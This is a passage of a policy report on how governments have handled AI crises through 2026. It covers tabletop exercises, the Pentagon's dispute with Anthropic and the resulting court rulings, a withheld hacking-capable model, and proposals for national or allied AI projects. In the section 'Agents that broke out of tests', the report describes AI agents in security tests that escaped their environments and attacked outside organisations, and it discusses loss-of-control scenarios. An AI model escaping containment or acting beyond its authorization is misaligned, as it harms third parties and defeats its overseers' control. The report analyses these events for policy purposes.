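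The federal government is less able to detect a threat than it was in 2024, because Trump revoked the order that required developers to report. METR's access to Anthropic resembled the access that Wasil and colleagues wanted for embedded auditors, but it was voluntary. Protecting model weights is still largely up to the developers.

### Where different designs agree

| Exercise | Runs | Crisis | What players lacked |
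|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | 43 | A race to build advanced AI | Robust international agreements |
| Two Moonshots | 6 | A Chinese crash programme, then an American claim of AGI | A way to check technical claims |
| Robot Insurgency | 4 | A cyberattack by runaway AI agents | Knowledge of the attacker, and a way to shut down selected machines |
| Viral Uplift | 10 | A pandemic caused by an AI-generated virus | Early warning of outbreaks |
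| European exercises | 3 | Criminal use of a state-backed model | An agreed crisis threshold and independent tests |
| CISA exercises | 2 | Security incidents involving AI systems | Contacts and rules for sharing information |

The most consistent finding is that governments need their own means of assessing AI models. Players wanted this in three exercises, in which a company claimed to have AGI, AI agents attacked infrastructure, and European officials had only a developer's claims about its own product. Wasil and colleagues reached a similar conclusion without running an exercise. Because the need appeared in such different crises, it is unlikely to result from the design of one scenario, though RAND was involved in all three exercises.

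Players agreed much less on what a government should do once it has the information. They split over whether to race China or negotiate with it, and over whether to restrict models or pursue the people misusing them. The second dispute arose in RAND's Viral Uplift scenario, whose 119 participants gave the highest priority to better disease surveillance (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, *Infinite Potential*, 2026). A health department could build that without any emergency power over AI developers.

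### Scripts, volunteers and low stakes

One objection is that organizers decide what goes wrong, so players facing a cyberattack ask for cyber defences and players facing a virus ask for disease surveillance. Treating Robot Insurgency as evidence that AI agents will escape human control would also be circular, because their escape is part of the script. RAND's centre receives money from donors such as Jaan Tallinn and Open Philanthropy, who have long worried about catastrophic AI risks, though RAND says donors have no influence over its findings.

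RAND's approach is to run many scenarios and look for needs that recur. It also plans to give some future groups the capabilities that earlier groups asked for, such as quick attribution of an attack, and see whether they help. The second method is better because players may ask for capabilities that would make little difference to their decisions.

How players were selected is a more serious problem. RAND invited officials whose offices dealt with AI, people who had shown an interest in it, and others recommended by its experts. It mixed technical and non-technical people from several departments, which helps, but a real cabinet might include members who think the danger is imaginary. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that their players were clustered too, and that their own views may have biased their conclusions. Choosing players this way probably makes governments look more willing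 to act on AI than they would be.

Players also don't face an election, a falling stock market or an angry call from a developer's chief executive. It is hard to say whether this makes them more or less willing to take drastic action. They won't suffer the consequences of acting, but they also don't feel the pressure a real president would be under to do something visible.

Girven replies that the aim is preparedness, not prediction. That is a good answer when an exercise reveals a missing phone number or an unwritten shutdown plan, because those gaps exist whatever the players have at stake. It does not help anyone using the games to forecast whether a president would seize a company. More realistic exercises might narrow the difference between how people act in games and in real crises. West and Gologorsky (2026) argue in *Train as you fight* that government agencies should run military-style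 cyber exercises, because plans and checklists alone leave weaknesses hidden. In exercises about an AI crisis, organizers could have real company lawyers contest the players' orders and real agency staff try to carry them out.

A game with low stakes can still be accurate. In September 1964, senior American officials took part in a Pentagon war game, Sigma II, in which bombing North Vietnam failed to make it give up and drew the United States deeper into the war. President Johnson began sustained bombing the following March, with much the same result. Sigma II is weak evidence that such games usually predict well, because historians have less reason to write about the ones that proved wrong. It is better evidence that leaders can see a policy fail in a game and adopt it anyway, much as American and British officials left many of the weaknesses found in their pandemic exercises unfixed.

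## How governments have handled AI crises since 2025

Unlike players in an exercise, American and European officials in 2026 had to deal with frontier developers that could take them to court. The Pentagon tried to make Anthropic drop two limits on military use of its Claude models. Weeks later Anthropic held back a new model because it was so good at hacking. In the summer, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing broke into other organisations' systems. None of these episodes came close to the scale of transformative AI, but they are the best evidence so far of how officials behave when the developer, its lawyers and the deadline are real.

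### The Pentagon's ultimatum

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. By mid-2025 Anthropic had a top-secret facility clearance and a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms for the military were looser than its ordinary ones and allowed offensive cyber operations, but they always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which an AI system could pick a target and fire without a person deciding. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not enforce them technically or see what the Pentagon did with the model.

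In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" in place of its usage restrictions. Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept two. From December its chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged emails and draft clauses with Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

Amodei thought Claude was not reliable enough to make lethal decisions alone, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it disagreed. Pentagon officials did not want a supplier adding its own limits to those the law already places on the armed forces. Michael also objected to Anthropic's offer to consider exceptions if the Pentagon called it in real time, which he described as an approval role in military operations.

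The Pentagon had a good reason to buy from someone else, but it then tried to stop other companies from dealing with Anthropic, which it had much less reason to do.

On 24 February the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave him until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth would designate it a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of defence work, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Bloomberg's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported both threats the same day. Fortune (2026) described the supply-chain label as one reserved for companies from adversary countries, such as China's Huawei.

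The threats were hard to reconcile, since one treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. They make more sense as bargaining, because either would have hurt the company. Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the Act against American companies would destroy the bipartisan support it depends on, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

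Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, allowing agencies such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. Anthropic received the formal letter on 4 March.

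Civilian agencies obeyed quickly. The General Services Administration, which runs much of the government's purchasing, announced that same Friday that it was suspending Claude. On Saturday the Nuclear Regulatory Commission turned down a request to use it, and by the end of the following week the Treasury had removed it.

Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, and no public document explains why. He had told Anthropic that other suppliers accepted his terms, so he may not have needed to compel Anthropic. Using the Act could also have started a risky dispute over whether it lets a buyer override a seller's usage policy. Anthropic did not give in to the threat, and the government used its power as a customer instead.

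### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon relied on two supply-chain statutes. Challenges under one of them must go to a particular appeals court, so Anthropic had to litigate in two courts at once.

On 26 March, Judge Lin, who was hearing the case in federal court in California, suspended the government's measures but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude by lawful means (Lin 2026). She reasoned that the Pentagon could have stopped using the model if it was worried about the chain of command, and that the wider measures looked like punishment. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reported that Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and said it contained dozens of factual errors.

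Her final ruling in August had the opposite outcome to the D.C. Circuit appeals court's September ruling in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026).

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Date of ruling | 27 August | 25 September |
| Law in question | A defence procurement provision, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
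| Whose sabotage counts as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To retaliate for public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |
| Fairness of the procedure | Unfair, with no chance to respond beforehand | Fair, with prompt notice and a chance to contest |
| Winner | Anthropic, on nearly all its claims | The Pentagon, by two votes to one |

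The conflict comes partly from the wording of the statutes. An American company that openly disagrees with the government fits more easily under "any person" than under "an adversary". But the judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted, which the difference in wording does not explain.

Lin and the appeals court also emphasized different facts about the technology. Lin relied on undisputed evidence that a deployed Claude model does not change and that Anthropic cannot access it to alter it or shut it down. The appeals court stressed that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, that these had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked, and that a disagreement about an overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Both descriptions can be true, because a company with no access to a deployed model has still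 decided, in training, what that model will refuse to do.

The appeals court's reasoning could therefore apply to any developer that trains its models to refuse some requests, which all the leading American ones do. Lin noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) expresses concern that contractors can no longer tell what counts as a supply-chain risk. Anthropic similarly objects, in its 13 October petition for a rehearing by the full court, that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors who have shown no hostility (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026).

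The full court had not answered by 20 November. On that date, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. For now, the 2018 law lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and out of its contractors' work on them. The California judgment permanently blocks the other designation, according to MeriTalk, and found that Hegseth had no authority to order a general boycott. Congress may also narrow the power. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026) mentions defence-bill language that would forbid labelling a domestic company a risk because it declined contract terms.

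Lin's ruling suggests that an emergency order is more likely to survive in court if officials document their reasons before announcing it and don't contradict those reasons in their emails. The government's whole written justification was a four-page memo that Michael dated 2 March, three days after Trump and Hegseth announced their decisions. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. The judge accepted that the government deserves deference on national security, but she would not defer to reasons that officials had assembled after the decisions and that their own emails contradicted.

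A supply-chain designation also does not stop a developer from training models. Anthropic announced its next major model 39 days after Trump's ban, and by then officials in Washington wanted to discuss it.

### A model the company held back

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not release the model to the public. In its tests, the model had found hidden software flaws faster and on a larger scale than any existing tool or human effort, according to Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. Anthropic limited access to about 40 technology companies, including Microsoft and Google, so they could repair their own systems first.

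That same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve Chair Jerome Powell called the heads of the largest American banks to the Treasury to warn them about the model. Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026) reported that they wanted to make sure banks were taking precautions against Mythos and similar models. Claims Journal's *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026) reported that the president's economic adviser, Kevin Hassett, later confirmed the meeting on television.

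It is the quickest official response in any of the three episodes, though luck and the company's cooperation explain much of the speed. Most of the bank chiefs were already in Washington for other meetings. Anthropic had also briefed senior officials before the announcement, according to RTÉ, so the government had more warning than the public dates suggest. Bessent and Powell needed no legal authority because they were only giving advice.

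A private briefing also offers a financial system only limited protection. Five chief executives attended this one, but thousands of smaller banks run software with the same kinds of flaws. The *Notice & Comment* article proposes a formal procedure for such meetings. Even a simple procedure that set out in advance who gets a warning and when would have helped the banks that were not represented.

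Foreign officials were worse off because they had to rely on what an American company and the American government chose to share, even though their banks might be exposed. Finance ministers and central bankers gathered in Washington the following week for the spring meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank, and Bloomberg's *Mythos AI Sparks Fear and Confusion Among Global Finance Elite* (2026) reported that they had far more questions than answers about the model.

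Relations between Anthropic and Washington improved quickly. On 17 April, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos. According to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency and NASA started using the model around the same time. Meanwhile, the Pentagon was still defending its view that Anthropic was too risky to have in its supply chain.

Anthropic, not any government, decided to hold the model back and when to end the restriction. On 9 June it put a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, on general sale with added safeguards, so defenders had 63 days to prepare. How much they needed that time is uncertain. Epoch AI's June review, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?*, found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Officials had acted two months earlier, on Anthropic's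 own account of its model. That was probably right, since a needless meeting does little harm, but they would have wanted much better evidence before ordering a company to stop training.

### Agents that broke out of tests

In July OpenAI disclosed that models in a security test had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that Claude had reached the internet during tests and attacked three outside organisations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). By 9 September Anthropic had reported four such incidents.

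These breaches are the closest events so far to the loss-of-control scenarios that officials have rehearsed. The agents did unauthorized damage to third parties that their developers had not intended. Four kinds of official or legal response followed.

**The White House Accord.** On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a set of voluntary commitments. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight as the main elements.

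The signed text set no dates. The White House published some on 3 December, after its AI task force had met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives them as follows:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, appoint an outside auditor, and publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
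| End of January 2027 | Bring basic in-house standards for the controls into effect, and try to convene independent directors to check that the company is complying |

The companies must hire auditors by the end of December, but the auditors have no deadline to finish. None of the five commitments requires a company to share its test results with the government or to delay a model, and the last is only an aim. A company that missed every date would be embarrassed but would not break the law, although Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the framework binding.

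The Accord may still matter in a later crisis. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the task force that agreed the dates, and the task force now knows whom to call at each company. One of its vice chairs is Emil Michael, who described Anthropic as a hostile party in March. An auditor who already knows a developer's systems could also give officials a second opinion within days, if the contract allows it.

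It is unclear how much the Accord was a reaction to the breaches, if at all. The administration had other reasons to want an agreement with the industry, and talks may have begun before July.

In October, the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail on the breaches and on whether they had affected any organisations in the EU. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes this as the first real test of the AI Act. On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that formal proceedings could open that month or slip to January. A Commission spokesperson said only that officials were still assessing the replies.

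Some of the delay was justified, because the Commission could not enforce these rules until 2 August. It then took between 60 and 73 days to ask its questions, longer than the about eight weeks it would in theory have needed to order restrictions on a model.

Its legal position is also contested, because the Act exempts research and both companies were running tests. Stanciuc cites people familiar with the Commission's thinking who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that lawyers doubt this. The answer may depend on whether the companies meant to sell the models in Europe.

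**California's suit.** On 16 November, California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. This is the most conventional response. A court can decide the case from what OpenAI knew and did, without predicting what a future model might do.

**The nonprofits' suit.** Four days earlier, Public Citizen and other nonprofits had asked a court in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models. They sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division under California's laws against unfair business practices, citing company leaders' own warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

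The warnings are useful evidence because a company will find it awkward to call its own chief executive's fears absurd. The suit faces other obstacles, though. Private parties who sue under California's unfair competition law must have lost money or property themselves. The state's supreme court accepted in 2023 that an organization can sometimes meet this test by spending staff time countering the practice, but meeting it does not establish a right to stop an industry. A judge would also have to weigh a disputed forecast of catastrophe against an immediate loss to five large companies.

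The suit is nevertheless the only one of these responses that seeks a halt. A single judge could grant a temporary injunction within weeks. The suit is unlikely to succeed, but it could have a very large effect, and governments would have little control over it.

### How the intervals compare

The table counts days from the event that prompted each act. For the summer breaches, the count starts on 31 July, by which time both companies had made their first disclosures. This makes the governments' responses look slightly faster than they were, because OpenAI first disclosed its breach earlier that month.

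| Event | Official or legal act | Days | Means used | Result by early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's public refusal, 26 February | Trump's ban on federal use | 1 | President's control of federal agencies | Agencies complied, then a court suspended the ban |
| Trump's ban, 27 February | First court order against it | 27 | Judicial review | Two later rulings conflict |
| Mythos announcement, 7 April | Treasury's meeting with bank chiefs | 0 | None needed | Banks warned |
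| Summer breaches, 31 July | White House Accord | 60 | Voluntary agreement | First deadlines at the end of December |
| Summer breaches | Commission's requests for information | 75 at most | AI Act | Officials assessing the replies |
| Summer breaches | Nonprofits' suit | 104 | State consumer law | Pending |
| Summer breaches | California's suit | 108 | State lawsuit | Pending |
| Summer breaches | Accord's minimum standards due | 184 | Voluntary agreement | Not yet due |

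Officials acted within a day when they controlled everything they needed. Trump could tell agencies what to buy, and Bessent could invite bankers to a meeting. They took two months or more whenever they needed a developer to act or had to find out what had happened inside one. The one-day figure also does not include the dispute that preceded the ban. The Pentagon and Anthropic had been arguing since the autumn, and the ban came 85 days after Michael's meeting with Anthropic on 4 December.

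The Accord alone took about as long as the shortest lead in Greenblatt's Plan C, and its minimum standards will arrive when two thirds of the longest lead has passed. At the pace Kinniment and colleagues reported, AI will by then be able to complete tasks about three times as long as those it could complete when the breaches came to light.

The table records governments working at their ordinary pace. Nobody treated the summer breaches as an emergency with a deadline, and a government that believed it had 60 days would presumably work faster. It might therefore be fairer to count only the time officials spent actively responding. But officials may not know when they are in such a window, and they would then work at the ordinary pace.

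### Why governments settled for voluntary terms

A lack of legal power only partly explains this. Breaking into computers is a federal crime, but the main statute is aimed at intentional break-ins, and a developer whose agents escaped from a test would deny intending one. American officials also had no clear authority to order a developer to contain its tests better. They could plausibly have demanded records under section 705 of the Defense Production Act, which was in force throughout the summer, but there is no public sign that they did.

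The February dispute further weakens the legal explanation. When the administration badly wanted something from a developer, it acted first and looked for legal authority afterwards, and a court later found that it had gone further than the law allowed. Doubts about its powers are therefore unlikely to be the main reason it held back in August.

A lack of information constrained governments, especially outside the United States. The Commission had to ask the companies what their agents had done, and foreign finance ministries knew little about Mythos. American officials knew more because Anthropic had briefed them on Mythos in advance and both companies disclosed their breaches. They knew that something serious had happened but probably couldn't judge how likely it was to happen again.

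The best explanation for the White House's response is that it did not want to do more. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president spoke approvingly of working with AI companies instead of regulating them. The government was also a customer. The Pentagon wanted Claude without restrictions, other agencies wanted Mythos, and a halt would have deprived them of better models. European officials, by contrast, seem willing to use their new enforcement power, but missing facts and an exemption of unclear scope are holding them up.

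The White House's choice can be read more charitably, since voluntary terms were quicker than a statute and six companies accepted them without a lawsuit. The Accord's deadlines may produce working audits before Congress passes any legislation. This will be easier to judge in February, after both deadlines have passed.

### If the danger were greater

A worse incident would change the politics, perhaps very quickly. Congress rewrote banking law in a day in 1933 and surveillance law in six weeks in 2001, after doing little about either while the danger seemed distant. Reluctance to intervene over a break-in at Hugging Face is therefore poor evidence of what a president would do if an AI agent shut down hospitals. It is better evidence of how a president would respond to a crisis without visible victims, such as a private warning that a company has automated its own research.

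The Anthropic dispute has a different weakness as a guide, because the government was trying to get more use out of a model. It shows that an administration may threaten a developer and punish it within days. But nobody has yet seen the American government use such pressure to slow a developer down, and officials who badly want a model may be the least willing to stop it. The case also involved one president and a company he had a political quarrel with, so a different administration could behave differently.

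Public records leave out whatever governments did in secret. Intelligence agencies may have examined the breaches within hours, and officials may have obtained private promises. If so, the table makes governments look slower than they were.

Officials could also learn of a future crisis later than they did in these episodes. In each one, the developer told the government or the public about the problem, and had commercial reasons to do so, such as keeping customers' trust. A company that believed its unreleased model was about to put it permanently ahead would have more reason to stay quiet. Officials would then lose the time between the event and its discovery by someone else, which none of these intervals includes.

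## Proposals to nationalize AI development or run it as a joint project

Governments have so far left frontier AI in private hands and relied mostly on voluntary promises. Several proposals go much further, and the most far-reaching would give a single organization the sole right to build advanced AI anywhere. The table sorts them by how much control the state takes rather than how much it owns, since a government could own 5% of a developer without having any say over its training runs, or have the power to veto every run without owning a share.

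| Option | Who owns the weights | Who commands | Who joins | What happens to rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions on private developers | Each developer | Company managers, subject to inspections or vetoes | All American frontier developers | American companies keep competing, and export controls hold back China |
| Merger of American developers | Unsettled, though the state controls military use | The US government, through contracts or a joint venture | Leading AI developers and cloud companies | American competitors join the project, and other countries get benefits if they stay out of the race |
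| Allied project | The new organization | Member states, with 52% of the votes for the United States | Nine founders, then other countries willing to invest | Members ban frontier training outside the project, and countries that defy the limit lose AI trade |
| Single world body | Presumably the body itself | Its member states | Ideally every country able to build advanced AI | Members ban all other advanced AI development |

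### Conditions on private developers

Some analysts call the mildest option soft nationalization, in which the state adds conditions one at a time. It might begin by placing officials on site, like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's resident inspectors at power plants. It could then vet staff and customers, require approval for large training runs, and eventually appoint directors.

People who use the term "nationalization" mostly mean it as a forecast. Companies such as Google and Microsoft are worth trillions of dollars and have built AI into the rest of their business, so buying them or separating out their AI teams would be extremely difficult. A government that can get what it needs by imposing conditions on these companies has little reason to try. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word can obscure as much as it clarifies. It predicts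 that each government's choice about full state control will depend on how it perceives the risks and on leaps in AI development.

This option is hard to assess as a whole because its conditions can be loose or very strict. For example, a shared limit on training runs would reduce competition between developers, but better security for model weights would not.

### A merger of American developers

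The best-known proposal is "The Project," part IV of *Situational Awareness*, an essay series that former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He predicted that by 2027 or 2028 the leading developers would "voluntarily" (his quotation marks) merge into a national effort. A few hundred core researchers would move to a secure site, and Congress would pay for an enormous computing cluster.

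Aschenbrenner doubts that this would require literal nationalization. He thinks the government, the cloud companies and the developers might form a joint venture, or the developers might work for the Pentagon as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. The government would control military uses, and companies would develop civilian products once the most dangerous period had passed. He leaves open who would own the weights. Allies would join a pact like the secret one Churchill and Roosevelt made on nuclear weapons, and other countries would share the peaceful benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects.

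The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) was a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence. Congress would fund multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the defense secretary would give AI-related items the top priority rating, DX. Supporters and critics often cite the recommendation as a call to nationalize AI development or run it as a joint project, but it contains nothing about merging companies, taking their model weights or making the resulting system safe. A year later, the commission's top recommendation was a new federal agency for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*.

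### A project owned by allies

Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, published in January 2026, includes a draft treaty. Its model is Intelsat, which the United States and its allies created in 1964 to own and run communications satellites. The project's founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, plus four countries essential to making chips: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Other countries, including China, could buy in later.

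The organization would own the models and hire one or more companies to build them. Members would need its approval for any training run above 10^27 operations, and would have to accept checks to confirm that the new model could not automate much AI research. Countries outside the project would receive part of the profits if they respected the same limit and did not attack members.

The United States would hold 52% of the equity, and the other eight founders would share 15%. Another 10% would be reserved for countries in good standing, and the remaining 23% would be for sale. If every share carried a vote, the United States could outvote everyone else combined on ordinary questions. Major decisions, such as when to deploy a model, would need two thirds of the votes. The United States could block any major decision but could not pass one alone. The nine founders together would hold 67%, just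 enough to pass one without outside support if they all agreed.

Voting rules would not restrain a government that seized the machines, so the plan adds physical checks. Half the computing power would be outside the United States, and leaders of every founding country could trigger kill switches in the data centres. Each founder would also hold part of the encrypted weights. One way to do this is Shamir's secret sharing. If six of nine founders must agree, the decryption key is the value at zero of a random polynomial of degree five, and each founder gets one other point on the curve. Any six points determine the curve and therefore the key, while five reveal nothing about the key.

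This protects stored copies of the weights better than copies in use. The project would have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and whoever controlled the machines running it might then be able to copy the weights.

Since writing the note, its author has become more hesitant about the whole idea, partly because ordinary commercial incentives now seem more likely to produce safe systems. Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) describes the work as unfinished and says Forethought has no current plans to continue most of it.

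### One project for the world

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes an institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its members would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still build narrow AI for particular tasks. *Taking control* (2023) adds closed facilities, security clearances, an isolated computer network and a global cap on computing power for outside projects.

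If it worked, MAGIC would do the most to end racing. But Hausenloy and colleagues explicitly leave aside its political feasibility and the laws needed to enforce the moratorium, which are the hardest parts. A government outside the consortium could ignore the moratorium, so members would have to be willing to coerce it.

### What governments and developers wanted in 2026

The US government has shown more interest in owning shares in AI companies than in running a project. *US government could take stakes in major AI companies* (Deutscher, 2026) reported on the possibility in June. By July, President Trump had spoken about such stakes and OpenAI had reportedly offered a 5% stake, according to Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026). A holding of that size would give taxpayers a share of the profits, but on its own it would give officials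 almost no power to stop a training run. It might also make them reluctant to stop one, since a halt would reduce the value of the shares.

Developers have proposed forms of oversight that leave them in charge of development. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts two plans published eight days apart. Under OpenAI's plan, a federal evaluator could test a model but not block its deployment. Anthropic proposed a system like aircraft certification, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. A government with power only over deployment could act too late if a company used a model only for its own research.

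In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that private owners should not hold. Adam Thierer argues against government control or ownership in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). No major government appears to have publicly proposed merging its AI developers or handing frontier AI to an international body. China's 2025 proposal for a World AI Cooperation Organization concerns governance and cooperation, not joint development of a model.

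### How large a national project could be

In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, Berg and Ho (2025) estimated for Epoch AI what the United States could build by the end of 2027. They assumed that the government would start the project, pool private chips and spend a share of GDP similar to the peak of the Manhattan Project (0.4%, or about $122 billion a year today) or the Apollo programme (0.8%, or about $244 billion). They also assumed that money and political support would be available, and looked for physical limits.

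Berg and Ho's first calculation assumes that the project spends $244 billion a year for three years, 80% of it on hardware. It also assumes that chips give 30% more computing power per dollar each year and that the project runs them for 100 days at 40% of their theoretical speed. This gives a training run of 1.2 × 10^29 operations. A second calculation, based on Nvidia's sales trend, gives hardware equivalent to 27 million H100 chips and a run of about 3 × 10^29 operations. Berg and Ho settled on an estimate of 2 × 10^29, which was about 500 times the largest known run at the time. A run of that size would arrive roughly two years ahead of the existing trend.

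The cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. Berg and Ho think this is achievable because companies already planned to install 8.8 gigawatts of new gas-fired capacity in 2027. They also suggest requisitioning nearby power plants under the Defense Production Act. The Act no longer allows requisition, so officials would have to rely on priority orders and allocation.

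Berg and Ho acknowledge two reasons the estimate could be too high. A war over Taiwan might both prompt the project and cut off its chips. Very large training runs also depend on a series of smaller test runs, which take time however much money is available.

Private spending has since passed the Apollo benchmark. Early in 2026, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta told investors to expect about $650 billion in capital spending that year, most of it related to AI, which is more than two and a half times the annual budget in the estimate. Epoch AI estimated that the world had over 15 million H100-equivalents of AI chips around the end of 2025, and that the total was doubling about every seven months. If that pace has held, the total is now around 45 million. American companies own most of these chips, so they may already have as much computing power as Berg and Ho expected a national project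 to assemble a year from now.

A national project would gain more computing power by pooling existing chips than by buying new ones. Berg and Ho calculated that pooling alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. But many of those chips serve paying customers, including government agencies, and diverting them to a training run would interrupt those services.

### What the Genesis Mission is

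The United States already has a programme, the Genesis Mission, that its organizers compare to the Manhattan Project. President Trump launched it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and told the Department of Energy to build a platform that combines the national laboratories' supercomputers, the government's scientific data, AI models and automated laboratories. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges, in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and critical materials, and 270 days to show the platform working on one of them. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Nvidia.

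The mission's purpose is to use AI to speed up science. The order does not aim to build superintelligence, merge developers, take their weights or restrict private training. Companies take part by agreement and keep their commercial work. The mission would rank below even the mildest option in the table above because it puts no conditions on how developers train their models.

The mission could still make a larger project easier to start. The Energy Department runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already has secure sites and staff with security clearances, and the mission has given it working relationships with the main AI developers. OpenAI had already agreed in January 2025 to run one of its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, which gave both the company and the government practice in running a private model on a government machine.

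### Whether one project would be harder to rob

Security is the best argument for state involvement. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites RAND's finding that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing model weights. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), from the consultancy Gladstone AI, claims that China's Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every leading American developer. Outsiders cannot check that claim, but a careful government would plan for the possibility that it is true.

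Aschenbrenner concludes that security alone makes a government project necessary. Researchers would accept vetting, monitoring and limits on their freedom to leave, and the state would guard the data centres. A single project would also have fewer security systems that could fail.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) replies that the state could provide or require the same protection at several companies. It also argues that a single project would be a more valuable target, so spies would attack it earlier and harder. Stronger defences would probably keep out criminal groups and weaker states, but China has the resources to keep trying and would have more reason to.

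The argument for government help is therefore much stronger than that for a merger. Merging might even weaken security at first, because thousands of people would move files, change systems and gain access to one another's secrets.

### Whether it would end racing and buy time for safety

If the closest competitor in Greenblatt's Plan C is also American, a merger would remove that competitor, and the merged developers could use their lead over China for safety work. That lead is probably longer, though theft could erase it. Aschenbrenner similarly argues that Western developers would have to coordinate before any of them could risk slowing down.

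Forethought accepts that a single project would reduce domestic racing but expects the gain to be smaller than it looks. Regulation could also restrain racing between separate companies, and teams inside one project might still compete. Competition also has some safety benefits, since companies inspect each other's products and publish safety research to look responsible. A merger would remove many of the outside experts with the skill and motive to expose a dangerous mistake.

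Supporters also expect pooling chips to lengthen the lead over China, which would leave more time for a pause just before superintelligence. The lead would grow only if China did not pool its own chips in response and bureaucracy did not cancel out the gain. Forethought thinks China probably would pool its chips.

Politics may be a bigger obstacle. Officials who had persuaded Congress to fund a race against China would find it hard to announce a six-month pause near the finish. This could easily happen under the commission's recommendation, which dedicates the programme to "racing" and sets no safety conditions. A law could reserve part of the lead for safety work, for example by requiring an independent test before each larger training run. Without such a rule, whether a project uses its lead for safety depends on the character of whoever runs it.

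### How rivals would react

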